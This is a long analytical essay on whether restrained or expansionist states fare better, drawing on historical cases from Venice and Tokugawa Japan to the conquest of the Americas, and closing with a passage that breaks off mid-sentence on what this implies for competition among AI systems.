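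Of the five cases, only Ragusa and the Hanseatic towns built their trade almost without conquest, and Ragusa was probably too weak to expand anyway. The cases are better evidence that a small polity can be rich than that a restrained one can beat an expansionist rival of equal strength.

### The growth of self-governing cities

Five famous republics are too few to show whether small trading states tended to do well. Stasavage studied 173 western European cities that had reached 10,000 people by 1500 and followed their populations from 1000 to 1800. For at least part of that time, local people in 81 of these cities chose their own government and controlled taxes, justice or defence. Those 81 cities stayed autonomous for an average of 341 years.

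On average they grew no faster than cities under princes. Both kinds grew by about 27 percent a century. But the effect of self-government changed with time. In one of Stasavage's models, which allows for geography and several other differences between cities, it is:

growth advantage = 37.3 − 0.295 × years + 0.0004 × years²

A newly autonomous city grows 37 percentage points per century faster than a similar city under a prince. This advantage falls to 12 points 100 years after the city gains autonomy and disappears after about 160 years. By 300 years, the autonomous city grows 15 points more slowly. In a model that compares each city with its own past, the advantage disappears after 108 years. If two cities start with 30,000 people and only one becomes autonomous, the non-autonomous city overtakes it after 327 years.

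Stasavage attributes this pattern to the guilds, the associations of merchants or craftsmen that usually controlled self-governing cities. Guilds protected their members' property, which encouraged trade, but also kept newcomers out of their professions. Keeping newcomers out did more damage as new industries and techniques appeared. A prince who taxed a whole city had a reason to let more people produce. Under the Visconti family, for instance, the towns of Lombardy lost the right to impose such restrictions in 1346.

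Stasavage found no sign that autonomous cities did worse after 1400, 1500 or 1600, as they might have if cannon had forced small states to pay for expensive walls and this had slowed their growth. He also found little evidence that these cities had been growing unusually fast in the century before they became autonomous, so their early success was probably not just the continuation of an older boom.

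The results for guilds are weaker. Stasavage did not measure barriers to entry, and he acknowledges that his explanation is an interpretation. The pattern is also less clear in the unadjusted figures than in the equation. The median city grew fastest in its first century of autonomy, but average growth was highest in the second, at 42 percent, because a few cities grew very quickly.

Population growth is also an imperfect measure of prosperity, because a city can stop growing while its inhabitants remain rich. Autonomy does not imply restraint either, since some of the Italian cities in the sample lost their independence to other self-governing cities, and both conquerors and victims count as autonomous.

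### The closing of Venice's ruling class

Venice is a more detailed example of how a merchant elite could turn against competition. Its early traders often used a contract called the *colleganza*. Usually, an investor who stayed at home supplied all the money, took 75 percent of the profit and bore any loss. The merchant who sailed with the goods took 25 percent of the profit. A capable merchant could therefore start trading without any capital.

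Newly rich families threatened Venice's old ones. Puga and Trefler found that by 1293–1296, 13 percent of the seats in the Great Council, Venice's parliament, belonged to families that had held none three decades earlier. From 1297 the leading families restricted entry, and in 1323 they made membership hereditary. They avoided a revolt partly by first admitting many families who might otherwise have led one, which more than doubled the council's size. They also created a secret council to suppress dissent.

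The nobles then took over the best trade. From the 1320s the state owned the large merchant galleys that carried silk, spices and other valuable goods, and only nobles could bid to operate them. Commoners took part in 51 percent of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 percent of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

Surviving contracts might give a misleading picture if different notaries served different customers, so Puga and Trefler looked at one notary who worked both before and after 1324. Commoners appeared in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts and 1 of his 34 later ones. The sample is small, but commoners' share also fell here. Commoners could still trade in bulk goods on less profitable routes.

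Control of the galleys later narrowed to a smaller group of nobles. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty people from 17 families held 38 percent of all galley shares. In 1506 one nobleman told his son to join the other galley operators in forcing down the price of wool in Valencia. The operators then colluded to raise the price in Venice.

Puga and Trefler argue that these barriers pushed Venetians out of long-distance trade and into industry and mainland property. If so, the closing of the elite may have encouraged territorial expansion, since Venice took much of northern Italy in the century after 1323. But Venice also had strategic reasons to expand there, such as protecting its food supply and Alpine routes against Milan.

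### Territory, trade routes or closed elites

France ended the independence of Venice, Genoa, Ragusa and the Dutch Republic between 1795 and 1806. Their lack of territory probably explains this better than anything that had happened to their trade. France also badly defeated Austria and Prussia, but they had enough land and people to give up provinces and fight again. In 1815 the great powers gave Venice and Ragusa to Austria and Genoa to the kingdom of Sardinia. The Dutch state returned, but as a monarchy enlarged with what is now Belgium.

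A lack of territory is a poor explanation for their earlier economic decline, because they had grown rich with even less. Havrylyshyn and Srzentić attribute Ragusa's decline mainly to the shift of trade from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic after the Portuguese reached India around the Cape of Good Hope in 1498. An earthquake in 1667 made matters worse. The new route did lasting damage only when the Dutch and English began to use it on a large scale. Until then, Ragusa's fleet kept growing, to a peak in about 1575, and Venice's spice trade recovered in the middle of the sixteenth century.

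New routes also hurt the Hanseatic League. Dutch ships sailed around Denmark and bypassed Lübeck, which had profited from moving goods overland between the Baltic and the North Sea. The league faced stronger rulers, too, who wanted its profits for their own merchants. Ivan III of Moscow closed the league's trading post in Novgorod in 1494, and Elizabeth I expelled its merchants from their London base in 1598. Changing routes cannot explain every decline, however, because the Dutch Republic was well placed for Atlantic trade and still lost its lead in the eighteenth century.

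Closed elites cannot explain why these republics declined. Ragusa's nobles closed their Great Council in 1332, and the city's most prosperous period came afterwards. Venice's Great Council became fully hereditary in 1323, and the city remained rich for centuries. A closed elite can govern competently while its main business is growing, but it may do more harm when that business declines and outsiders have better ideas, which is roughly what Stasavage proposes.

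### What other states copied

The republics influenced others more than their size would suggest, but not all of that influence came through imitation. Ragusa's councils resembled Venice's partly because Venice had ruled the city for a century and a half. German merchants and settlers carried Lübeck's law along the Baltic, often into towns they had founded.

Commercial methods spread more easily. Puga and Trefler regard the *colleganza* as a direct forerunner of the joint-stock company, because it limited an investor's losses to the amount invested. But merchants elsewhere in the Mediterranean used similar contracts, so Venice does not deserve all the credit. Ragusa's decision in 1377 to isolate travellers from places with plague became a model for other ports.

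The republics had more imitators than descendants (in Rendall's terms, more "students" than "babies"), and some of their imitators were expansionist. After the Dutch leader William of Orange became king of England in 1689, England adopted methods that the Dutch had used for decades, especially long-term public borrowing backed by taxes. Britain used the money to fight France and enlarge its empire, and it defeated the Dutch Republic in the war of 1780 to 1784.

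## States that turned inward or stayed neutral

Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) is a better test than Ragusa of how a restrained polity fares, because it was strong enough to attack its neighbours. By 1721 it had more people than France. Japanese armies had tried to conquer the Asian mainland shortly before the Tokugawa shoguns took power, but the shoguns never sent an army there.

### Japan after the invasions of Korea

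In 1592 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just united Japan after more than a century of civil war, invaded Korea on his way to China. *East Asian International Relations*, an essay by the political scientist David Kang for the Association for Asian Studies, puts his force at more than 160,000 men on about 700 ships. Korean and Chinese forces stopped the invasion, and the Japanese withdrew after Hideyoshi died in 1598.

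Tokugawa Ieyasu won the struggle to succeed Toyotomi Hideyoshi but left Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, with their own domains and soldiers. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*, the new regime's foreign policy aimed above all to keep the daimyo from gaining foreign profits, weapons or allies. Ieyasu restored relations with Korea in 1607. From 1633 the government banned Japanese people from going abroad without permission, and in 1639 it excluded the Portuguese, whose missionaries it saw as a political threat.

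Japan stayed in contact with other countries under these rules. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, and three daimyo handled relations with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the peoples to the north. Howell (2024), in *Foreign Relations and Coastal Defense under the Mature Tokugawa Regime*, notes that the shogunate could not act alone in foreign affairs because it had to take account of some of these lords. European books on medicine and astronomy also reached Japanese scholars. Trade did shrink, largely because Japan's mines were running out of metal to export and its farmers had begun to produce goods it once imported, such as sugar and silk.

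Japan's restraint did not extend to all its neighbours. In 1609 the daimyo of Satsuma conquered the Ryukyu kingdom with the shogun's approval, and Japan tightened its control over the Ainu in the north throughout the period. The shoguns were more cautious about the mainland. In the 1640s, officers of the collapsing Ming dynasty asked for Japanese troops to fight the Manchus, but the shogunate sent none. The failure in Korea must have made another invasion look unpromising, so defeat contributed to Japan's restraint, as it did to Sweden's.

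### Incomes during the long peace

After crushing a rebellion in 1638, the shogunate faced no major war until the 1860s. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates that Japan's population grew from 17 million in 1600 to 31 million in 1721, but only to 32 million by 1846. Income per head barely rose before 1721 but grew by a third over the next 125 years. The table gives the paper's figures for income per head in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences. Those for Japan could be wrong by about 10 percent.

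| Country | 1600 | About 1720 | About 1800 | About 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 667 | 675 | 828 | 903 |
| China | 865 | 950 | 614 | 600 |
| Britain | 1,077 | 1,605 | 2,080 | 2,997 |

Japan overtook China in average income. China's Qing rulers conquered much of Central Asia in the eighteenth century, while their subjects' average income fell. But Britain was also conquering territory, and its average income nearly tripled. Population and technology probably explain these differences better than foreign policy does. China's population, for example, more than doubled between 1700 and 1850.

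Peace doesn't obviously explain Japan's growth either. Income per head rose by about 0.13 percent a year between 1450 and 1600, when Japan was mostly in civil war, almost the same rate as between 1600 and 1846. The earlier estimates are much less certain, and they count weapons production as income. But Bassino and colleagues also report that famines became rarer during the civil wars, because lords who controlled their land more directly could respond better to bad harvests. Rivalry may have forced Japan's warlords to govern better, as Scheidel thinks it forced Europe's kings to do.

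### China's peaceful and violent frontiers

Japan's neighbours were also unusually peaceful towards one another. Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, counts only two wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam between 1368 and 1841: China's invasion and occupation of Vietnam from 1407 to 1428, and Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea. Europe's great powers, by contrast, fought one another almost constantly for much of that time.

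Kang's explanation is the tribute system. The rulers of Korea and Vietnam acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior and regularly sent him missions with gifts. In return, he formally recognized them and mostly left them to govern themselves. On this view, states that already agree on their rank can avoid fighting over it.

Turchin, in *Pax Sinica (AD 1368-1841)*, calls the rarity of war among the four states remarkable, but China was far less peaceful on its other frontiers. Kang counted 331 uses of force by China against outsiders in the same period, of which 244 were clashes with Central Asian peoples. Between 1690 and 1757 the Qing conquered Xinjiang and Tibet and destroyed the Zunghar state, the last great power of the steppe. This fits Turchin's theory that war is most intense where very different peoples meet.

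*East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (Hui, 2017) disputes Kang's count of wars and his explanation. Kang leaves out a Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788, and excludes two Manchu invasions of Korea because the Manchus had not yet conquered China. Adding all three makes five wars in 473 years, which is still very few. More importantly, Hui argues that China left Vietnam and Korea alone because attacking them had repeatedly ended in disaster. Failed campaigns in Korea helped bring down the Sui dynasty in the early seventh century, and Vietnamese forces defeated four later dynasties.

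Hui contrasts Vietnam with neighbouring Yunnan. Chinese dynasties had invaded both, and both later became independent kingdoms. The Mongols destroyed Yunnan's kingdom in 1253, so when the Ming arrived, no state remained to organise resistance. The Ming sent in millions of settlers, and Yunnan is still part of China. The Ming also annexed Vietnam, but the rebel leader Le Loi drove them out within about twenty years and then prudently sent tribute to Beijing.

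Evidence from Vietnam gives Kang's side some support. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) classified 279 violent incidents in a Vietnamese court history covering 1365 to 1789, and found that 69 percent were internal. Vietnam's rulers paid little military attention to their border with China. But Hui's explanation could still hold, because a state that has recently beaten its larger neighbour may feel safe without a large garrison. Ryukyu is harder for Hui to explain, because China never tried to invade it even though Ryukyu could hardly have resisted. The sea may have protected Ryukyu from China, but it did not stop Satsuma from invading.

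Agreement on rank did not always restrain China's rulers. The first Ming emperor told his successors not to invade Vietnam, Korea, Japan or twelve other states, but his son invaded Vietnam in 1406, eight years after his death. Selection can have little effect on an orientation that changes so quickly. China was also restrained towards some neighbours and expansionist towards others in the same period, so any test that gives each polity a single score for expansionism would misdescribe it. The two policies may have been connected, since Hui points out that wars in Inner Asia often left China with few troops to spare for Korea or Vietnam.

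### The end of the Ming voyages

The Yongle emperor, who invaded Vietnam, also sent large fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He. Between 1405 and 1433, seven expeditions, some with more than 25,000 men, visited Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. They mainly sought tribute and prestige, but could use force. In 1411 Zheng He brought a captured Sri Lankan ruler back to China. The voyages stopped after 1433, and the government let the fleet decay.

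Historians usually explain the decision by the cost of the voyages, the Mongol threat in the north and officials' hostility to the court eunuchs who ran the expeditions. Yongle, the voyages' main supporter, had died in 1424, and the war in Vietnam had also been expensive. China gave up a strong naval presence in the Indian Ocean, where the Portuguese met no Chinese fleet when they arrived in 1498. Zheng He had founded no colonies, so China had no overseas empire to give up. Private Chinese merchants kept trading, often illegally.

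The timing of China's decline fits badly with the many popular accounts that trace its nineteenth-century weakness to the decision to end the voyages. Bassino and colleagues estimate that China's income per head was $990 in 1450 and $1,103 in 1700. It fell steeply only after that, nearly three centuries after the last voyage. Chinese forces could also still beat Europeans at sea and on the coast, as they did when they took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662.

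More voyages might have kept Chinese shipbuilders ahead, but Zheng He had no naval rival of similar strength. If Hoffman's tournament model is right, the fleet would have needed such a rival as well as continued funding to prepare China for British steamships in 1840.

### Neutral Switzerland and neutral Belgium

The Swiss expanded their territory before they adopted neutrality. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2021) traces the policy to 1515, when a French army defeated them at Marignano in northern Italy. The change was more gradual than that date suggests, since Bern conquered the region of Vaud from Savoy in 1536. Religion later gave the Swiss another reason for caution, because their Catholic and Protestant cantons would probably have joined opposite sides in the Thirty Years' War, and that could have broken up the confederation. They stayed out, and in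 1647 agreed to raise a joint force of 36,000 men to guard their borders.

Mountains and militias made Switzerland hard to invade. According to Swissinfo, its mercenaries also protected it. Rulers across Europe hired them, and any ruler who attacked Switzerland risked having his own Swiss troops called home to defend it.

None of this stopped the French from invading in 1798. Swiss neutrality began to last in 1815, when the great powers recognised it, although the mountains had not changed. *Why Is Switzerland a Neutral Country?* attributes the powers' decision to their wish for a buffer between France and Austria. Being a buffer was not safe in itself, since buffer states were the most likely to die in Fazal's study. It helped Switzerland because each neighbour preferred a neutral country that could guard its own passes to the risk of a rival controlling them.

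Belgium had an equally formal guarantee of permanent neutrality, which the great powers, including Prussia, gave in 1839. The guarantee held in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war and Britain pressed both to stay out of Belgium. In August 1914 Germany invaded because Belgium's flat terrain offered a way around the fortresses on France's eastern border. Switzerland had about half of Belgium's population but mobilised a similar number of soldiers, and its terrain offered no similar route.

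The Netherlands also benefited from being useful to Germany. An earlier German plan included crossing Dutch territory, but Moltke dropped that part, partly because he wanted Germany to keep importing goods through neutral Dutch ports.

Belgium was still occupied for four years, but the guarantee gave Britain a reason to enter the war, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918. Belgium, too, had shown restraint only towards some peoples. It had annexed the Congo in 1908, after King Leopold II's private regime there caused an enormous number of deaths.

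### Steamships and Japan's turn to conquest

Tokugawa Japan needed no guarantor while the sea kept stronger powers away. Storms and Japanese resistance had defeated two Mongol invasions in the thirteenth century, and Qing China never tried to invade. Steam power and better naval guns removed much of this protection. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought four warships to the approaches to Edo, now Tokyo, and threatened to bombard the city unless Japan agreed to a treaty. Edo had about a million people and depended on food shipped by sea. When Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854, the shogunate signed the treaty.

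Peace had probably helped make Japan vulnerable. Arrighi notes in *The Five-Hundred Years' Peace* that East Asian states had no arms race comparable to Europe's. The lack of one did little harm while they were all at peace, but it left them exposed to outsiders whose weapons had improved through constant war. Industrialisation widened the gap, and Britain had industrialised for many reasons besides war. Even so, the episode resembles Schmookler's parable, in which one aggressor can end a peace that everyone else accepts.

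In 1868 some of the daimyo whom the Tokugawa had tried to contain overthrew them, and Japan's new government imported Western industry and military methods. In 1876 it used warships to impose a trade treaty on Korea, much as Perry had done to Japan. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Korea had also limited foreign contact for centuries, but it was smaller, lay between China, Russia and Japan, and modernised its army later. The difference in their fates suggests that a restrained state could survive the technological gap if it had time to catch up. Japan had remained independent for decades before it acquired an empire, so the comparison does not show that it needed one to survive.

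Japan's empire grew until 1942, when it included much of China and Southeast Asia. By the end of 1945, about three million Japanese and far more people in the countries Japan had invaded had died, and the Allies occupied Japan. It lost nearly everything it had conquered since 1895. It kept mainly the older acquisitions of Hokkaido and the Ryukyu Islands, although the United States governed Okinawa until 1972.

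Japan renounced war in its 1947 constitution and has not tried to take territory by force since. Its economy grew by around 9 or 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and it became one of the world's richest countries with far less land than it had ruled in 1942. Judged by survival and prosperity, Japan did better under restraint than as an empire, though its wars had made it much more influential for half a century.

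This comparison involves roughly the same society in different circumstances. Postwar Japan inherited factories, engineers and schools from the imperial period, and could copy technology that the Tokugawa had never seen. It also had American protection and access to American markets. In 2022 the government announced a plan to raise defence spending to 2 percent of national income by 2027, citing threats from China, North Korea and Russia.

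## How disease, geography and missing losers distort the record

Historians know a great deal about Japan's failed conquests because Japan survived them. Many other polities that attacked their neighbours and lost left behind no state and few documents. Studying mainly the winners leads to survivorship bias, the error of using only successful cases to judge what brings success.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 500 expansionist and 500 restrained polities start with equal strength. Centuries later, 50 of the expansionist polities and 10 of the restrained ones are great powers. Another 300 expansionist and 150 restrained polities no longer exist, and the rest survive as lesser states.

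| Measure | Expansionist | Restrained | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the great powers | 83% | 17% | Influence |
| Chance of becoming a great power | 10% | 2% | Influence |
| Chance of surviving | 40% | 70% | Survival |
| Share of the land, if a great power holds 20 times as much as a lesser state | 68% | 32% | Size |

A historian who studied only the great powers would find that five in six were expansionist. That correctly describes who shaped world politics, but a king who attacked his neighbours on the strength of it would lower his chance of keeping his state from 70 percent to 40 percent. These figures don't measure whether anyone became more prosperous.

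Gaps in the records can also make the difference in survival look smaller. If documents exist for every survivor but for only one in ten of the polities that disappeared, a historian will know of 230 expansion_polities, of which 200 survived, and 365 restrained ones, of which 350 survived. The survival rates will appear to be 87 and 96 percent, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of the actual 30.

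Business research has the same problem. Krakovsky (2004) describes organisational researcher Jerker Denrell's argument that risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, so a sample of top firms makes risk-taking look like a cause of success. People also tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Frederick the Great's reputation similarly owes something to the timely death of Empress Elizabeth.

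Choosing cases from a successful region can be as misleading as choosing successful states. The theory that keeping workers' organisations weak helps poor countries grow rested largely on a few fast-growing economies. Geddes (1990) tested it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Among East Asian countries, labour repression accounted for 56 percent of the variance in growth between 1960 and 1982. In a much larger sample of developing countries, it accounted for only 7 percent, and growth was slightly slower where repression was greater. A theory of conquest based on western Europe's great powers could fail elsewhere in the same way.

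*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, points out that judging such bias depends on choosing the right set of cases for comparison. For a general law about expansion, that set must include weak states as well as the great powers Rendall studied.

### Deaths in the Americas

The conquest of the Americas is the largest case in which people could mistake the effects of disease for those of expansionism. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues combined 119 regional estimates and estimated that about 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. Only about 6 million remained in 1600, a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90 percent. Their summary for general readers, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (World Economic Forum, 2019), puts the deaths at 56 million, about a tenth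 of the world's population.

Such a loss is plausible because the survivors of one new disease soon faced another. If eight diseases each killed 30 percent of the people still alive, about 6 percent of the population would remain (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). Many of these diseases came from farm animals. The Americas had few domesticated animals, which helps explain why few diseases travelled the other way.

The total is much less certain than the percentage. Koch and colleagues used every earlier estimate without judging its quality, and those for Mexico range from under 3 million to over 52 million. Estimates for Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where Columbus founded his first colony, range from 60,000 to 8 million. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations*, a review of ancient DNA, describes small island populations, which fits the lower figures better. But even if only 40 million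 people had lived in the Americas in 1492, as many researchers once thought, a fall to 6 million would be a loss of 85 percent.

In *Did Colonialism Cause Global Cooling?*, Degroot objects that Koch and colleagues relied on dated scholarship. He says newer work has found little evidence that epidemics spread across all of the Americas before the seventeenth century.

Ice cores provide some indirect evidence about the timing of the deaths. As farmers died, plants grew back over their fields and took carbon dioxide out of the air. In *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, King, Bauska and colleagues (2024) found that carbon dioxide fell gradually between 1516 and 1670, whereas an earlier ice core had suggested a sudden drop around 1610. The gradual fall fits the abandonment of a great deal of farmland, but it is a poor measure of the death toll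 because regrowth also depends on how much land each person had farmed.

Researchers also disagree about why so many people died. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts the view that the peoples of the Americas were innately vulnerable to unfamiliar diseases with the view that disease acted together with war, killings and the breakdown of society. If forced labour and hunger made the epidemics deadlier, conquest caused some of the deaths. Treating disease as an entirely separate cause would then understate how much the conquerors' aggression contributed to their success.

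### Epidemics and allies in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto et al., 2002) reports that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519–1520, and that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. The later epidemics came too late to explain Cortés's victory, but they help explain how Spain kept Mexico. They may not have been European diseases. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspected a native fever that rodents carried and drought made worse, but geneticists have since found *Salmonella* bacteria in victims of the 1545 epidemic.

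The timing in Peru is less clear. Koch and colleagues cite reports that smallpox killed 30 to 50 percent of the people in Inca territory in the late 1520s, before Pizarro captured Atahualpa. Degroot's objection casts some doubt on such an early epidemic. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* puts the Inca Empire's population at about 10 million in 1532, 8.3 million around 1550 and one million in 1791. If those figures are right, most of the decline came after the conquest.

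Smallpox reached Mexico during the Spanish conquest. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* traces it to an expedition that the governor of Cuba sent in 1520 to replace Cortés. The disease took five months to travel from the coast to Tenochtitlan, where it killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. But it also killed many of Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin, a ruler of Tlaxcala who had supported him.

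The state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the Spanish conquest would have been impossible without Native allies, above all the Tlaxcalans. They fought Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. They gave him food, a safe place to retreat to and tens of thousands of warriors.

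Carballo thinks the Tlaxcalans misjudged the bargain. Powerful cities in the region usually taxed their subjects but let them run their own affairs, so Tlaxcala had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. It still kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its soldiers took part in Spanish conquests from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

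The Spaniards contributed horses, guns and steel, and HistoryNet rates their arms above local ones in virtually every category. Even so, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan on the night of 30 June 1520, before smallpox reached the city, and killed hundreds of his men, although he already had Tlaxcalan help. Without the epidemic or the Tlaxcalans, he probably couldn't have taken the capital in 1521. He might instead have held a port, as the Portuguese did in Asia, or looked for allies among the Aztecs' other enemies.

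Hernando de Soto's career suggests that ambition alone was not enough for conquest. He served under Pizarro in Peru, where the Spaniards exploited an Inca civil war and won over some of the empire's subjects. When he landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, he was no less eager for conquest, but his circumstances were much worse. The expedition marched through the south-east for about four years without finding a comparable empire to capture or a lasting ally. De Soto died on the way, and about half his men eventually reached Mexico.

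Further north, disease sometimes arrived before the colonists. *New Hypothesis for Cause of Epidemic among Native Americans, New England, 1616–1619* gives estimated death rates between a third and 90 percent. The epidemic nearly emptied the village of Patuxet, where English colonists founded Plymouth in 1620.

*New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans*, the research institute DRI's summary of radiocarbon evidence, reports that North America's population peaked around 1150 and then declined, with a brief recovery around 1500. In Archaeology's *Making History*, the archaeologist Robert Kelly says that Europeans arriving three or four centuries earlier "wouldn't have lasted a day". That is probably an exaggeration, since earlier colonists might also have brought epidemics. But conquest was slow even after 1500. According to Nautilus, the historian Kathleen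 DuVal found that Native peoples remained a majority in North America until the mid-1700s and controlled most of its land for a century after that.

### Tropical Africa before and after quinine

In tropical Africa, disease protected the inhabitants from Europeans. Curtin (1961), in *The White Man's Grave*, estimates that in the late eighteenth century, 300 to 700 of every 1,000 European newcomers to the West African coast died in their first year. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of these deaths. Africans who had survived malaria in childhood usually had only mild attacks as adults.

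Europeans tried repeatedly to get past this barrier. In the early 1570s, the Portuguese commander Francisco Barreto led several hundred soldiers up the Zambezi towards the gold of the Mutapa kingdom, but fever ruined his army and he died in 1573. In 1792, 269 British colonists left for the island of Bulama, off West Africa. By November 1793, all but nine had died or deserted. A British expedition up the Congo in 1816 turned back after 21 of its 54 explorers died, according to Hektoen International.

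Steamships alone didn't solve the problem of disease. A private steamer expedition to the Niger in 1832–1834 lost 83 percent of its European staff, and a government expedition in 1841–1842 lost 35 percent. In 1830 the British government had decided, mainly for medical reasons, to withdraw as many Europeans as possible from Sierra Leone.

Treatment improved in the 1840s, when naval doctors turned against heavy bleeding and large doses of mercury and began recommending regular quinine. In 1854 a steamer went further up the Niger and the Benue than any Europeans had before, and nobody died. Annual deaths in the navy's African squadron fell from 65 per 1,000 men in 1825–1845 to 27 per 1,000 in 1858–1867. Most of the conquest came after 1880, when Europeans also had breech-loading rifles and machine guns. By 1914 they ruled nearly the whole continent except Ethiopia and Liberia.

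Curtin says the medical reforms permitted the conquest but did not directly cause it. *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983) casts doubt on whether they were necessary. The French used little quinine and lost many men to malaria, yet their empire expanded steadily because African recruits did more and more of the fighting. Living conditions improved after the conquests, and deaths fell. Algeria's annual death rate, for example, fell from 77 per 1,000 in 1837–1847 to 11 in 1892.

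Curtin's later research partly supports this objection. *Disease and empire* (Curtin, 1998) reports that deaths from disease among European soldiers in barracks fell by nearly 90 percent between about 1815 and 1914, but that soldiers on campaign in the tropics continued to die at the old rates. Quinine probably mattered more for exploration and administration than for fighting. In Africa, as in Mexico, local soldiers enabled small numbers of Europeans to conquer large populations.

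European ambitions also grew in the 1880s, as governments hurried to claim land before their rivals did, but the obstacles to conquest had changed much more than the willingness to attempt it. Britain and France were already expansionist. Britain had by then spent more than a century conquering India, and France had invaded Algeria in 1830.

### Terrain, animals and islands

Geography can make expansion seem to help polities survive even when expansion has no effect. Suppose there are 100 expansionist and 100 restrained polities, and that mountains or the sea protect 80 of the expansionist polities but only 20 of the restrained ones. Protected polities have a 75 percent chance of surviving and exposed ones a 25 percent chance, whether or not they are expansionist. On average, 65 expansionist and 35 restrained polities will survive. A researcher who ignored geography would conclude that expansion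 nearly doubles a polity's chance of survival.

The sea protected Britain, which lost its war in America in 1783 without an enemy army reaching London, whereas Prussia's wars brought Russian troops into Berlin. But the sea protected islanders only from enemies who lacked the ships to reach them. Invaders who came by sea conquered both the Moriori and the peoples of the Caribbean.

Some regions also had many more kinds of useful animals. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 14 large mammals that people domesticated before the twentieth century. The wild ancestors of 13 lived in Eurasia and North Africa, while the ancestor of the other, the llama, lived in South America. Eurasians therefore had horses for war and oxen for ploughing, as well as long exposure to diseases from livestock. The Aztecs had no horses, so they couldn't have built a cavalry however expansionist they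 were.

Closeness to the steppe helped predict where large states arose in Turchin and colleagues' study. It may have influenced how expansionist states were as well as how strong they became. Frequent raids could have led people to value war while also forcing them to build larger states. Warlike values and large size would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

### When strength comes first

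Strong states are better able to expand, so expansionism may result from success. Denrell has studied how early success can make later success easier. When it does, the highest performers may not be the most capable, because an extreme result usually reflects lucky early gains that grew. A state that wins one rich province by luck can pay for another war and create a class of officers who depend on conquest. Cederman and colleagues found that states with earlier conquests tended to win more land, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a lasting preference for war.

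Winners also distort the record by exaggerating how much their own courage and determination mattered. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* notes that Spaniards who petitioned for rewards deliberately understated the size of Native forces. The Tlaxcalans replied with a painted history in which they rescue Cortés during the siege of Tenochtitlan.

The Tlaxcalans' version served their interests too. One of their illustrations, described by Carballo, shows local people welcoming Cortés with food, although other sources show that the two sides fought. A map by the neighbouring Otomi shows Spanish horsemen beheading people. Anyone who relied on the Spanish petitions would credit a few hundred ambitious men with a victory won mostly by Mesoamerican armies.

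### Who could profit from weak neighbours

Defenders of the strong claim can accept most of this evidence and reply that disease and terrain explain only where expansion succeeded. Smallpox alone didn't make Mexico Spanish, since a Spain that wanted only trade might have spread the same epidemic without gaining any territory. On this view, only polities willing to expand could gain territory when disease weakened their neighbours.

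A polity that never takes land by force will gain little when its neighbours weaken, apart from land it can buy or is offered. This is a good argument that expansionist polities grow larger, but a much weaker argument that they survive longer, because restrained polities can also benefit from disease and terrain. Malaria protected African kingdoms for centuries whether or not they were warlike, and the Alps helped protect neutral Switzerland.

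The argument also doesn't show that expansion was usually a good strategy. Suppose 100 expansionist states start out the same size. Five of them find neighbours weakened by disease and grow to ten times their original size, while the other 95 each lose a tenth of their land in failed wars. The average state is then about 36 percent larger, even though 95 of the 100 have shrunk. Cortés found both a population with no immunity to smallpox and a powerful local ally, and few would-be conquerors had either.

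Polities without a lasting commitment to expansion could sometimes take such opportunities too. Neutral Belgium had no colonies when its king, Leopold II, gained recognition as ruler of the Congo in 1885. By then, other Europeans had already explored the river, and quinine and steamships were widely available.

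## What carries over to competition among AI systems

Several writers on AI expect competition among AI systems, or among the companies and governments that use them, to work much as it did among Schmookler's tribes. The comparison is reasonable in principle, because selection needs only variation, inheritance and unequal success, and software can have all three. But AI systems reproduce, compete and make agreements differently from polities, in some ways that would strengthen selection for expansion and others that would weaken it.

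### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad, and it can come about without anyone wanting to expand, as the spread of farming did.

He describes three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong coordination could achieve the same thing without a central authority, as it did among the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. A strong defensive advantage would let communities ignore their competitors, as the sea once did for foragers on remote islands.

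If competition is bound to shape the future when all three are missing, then:

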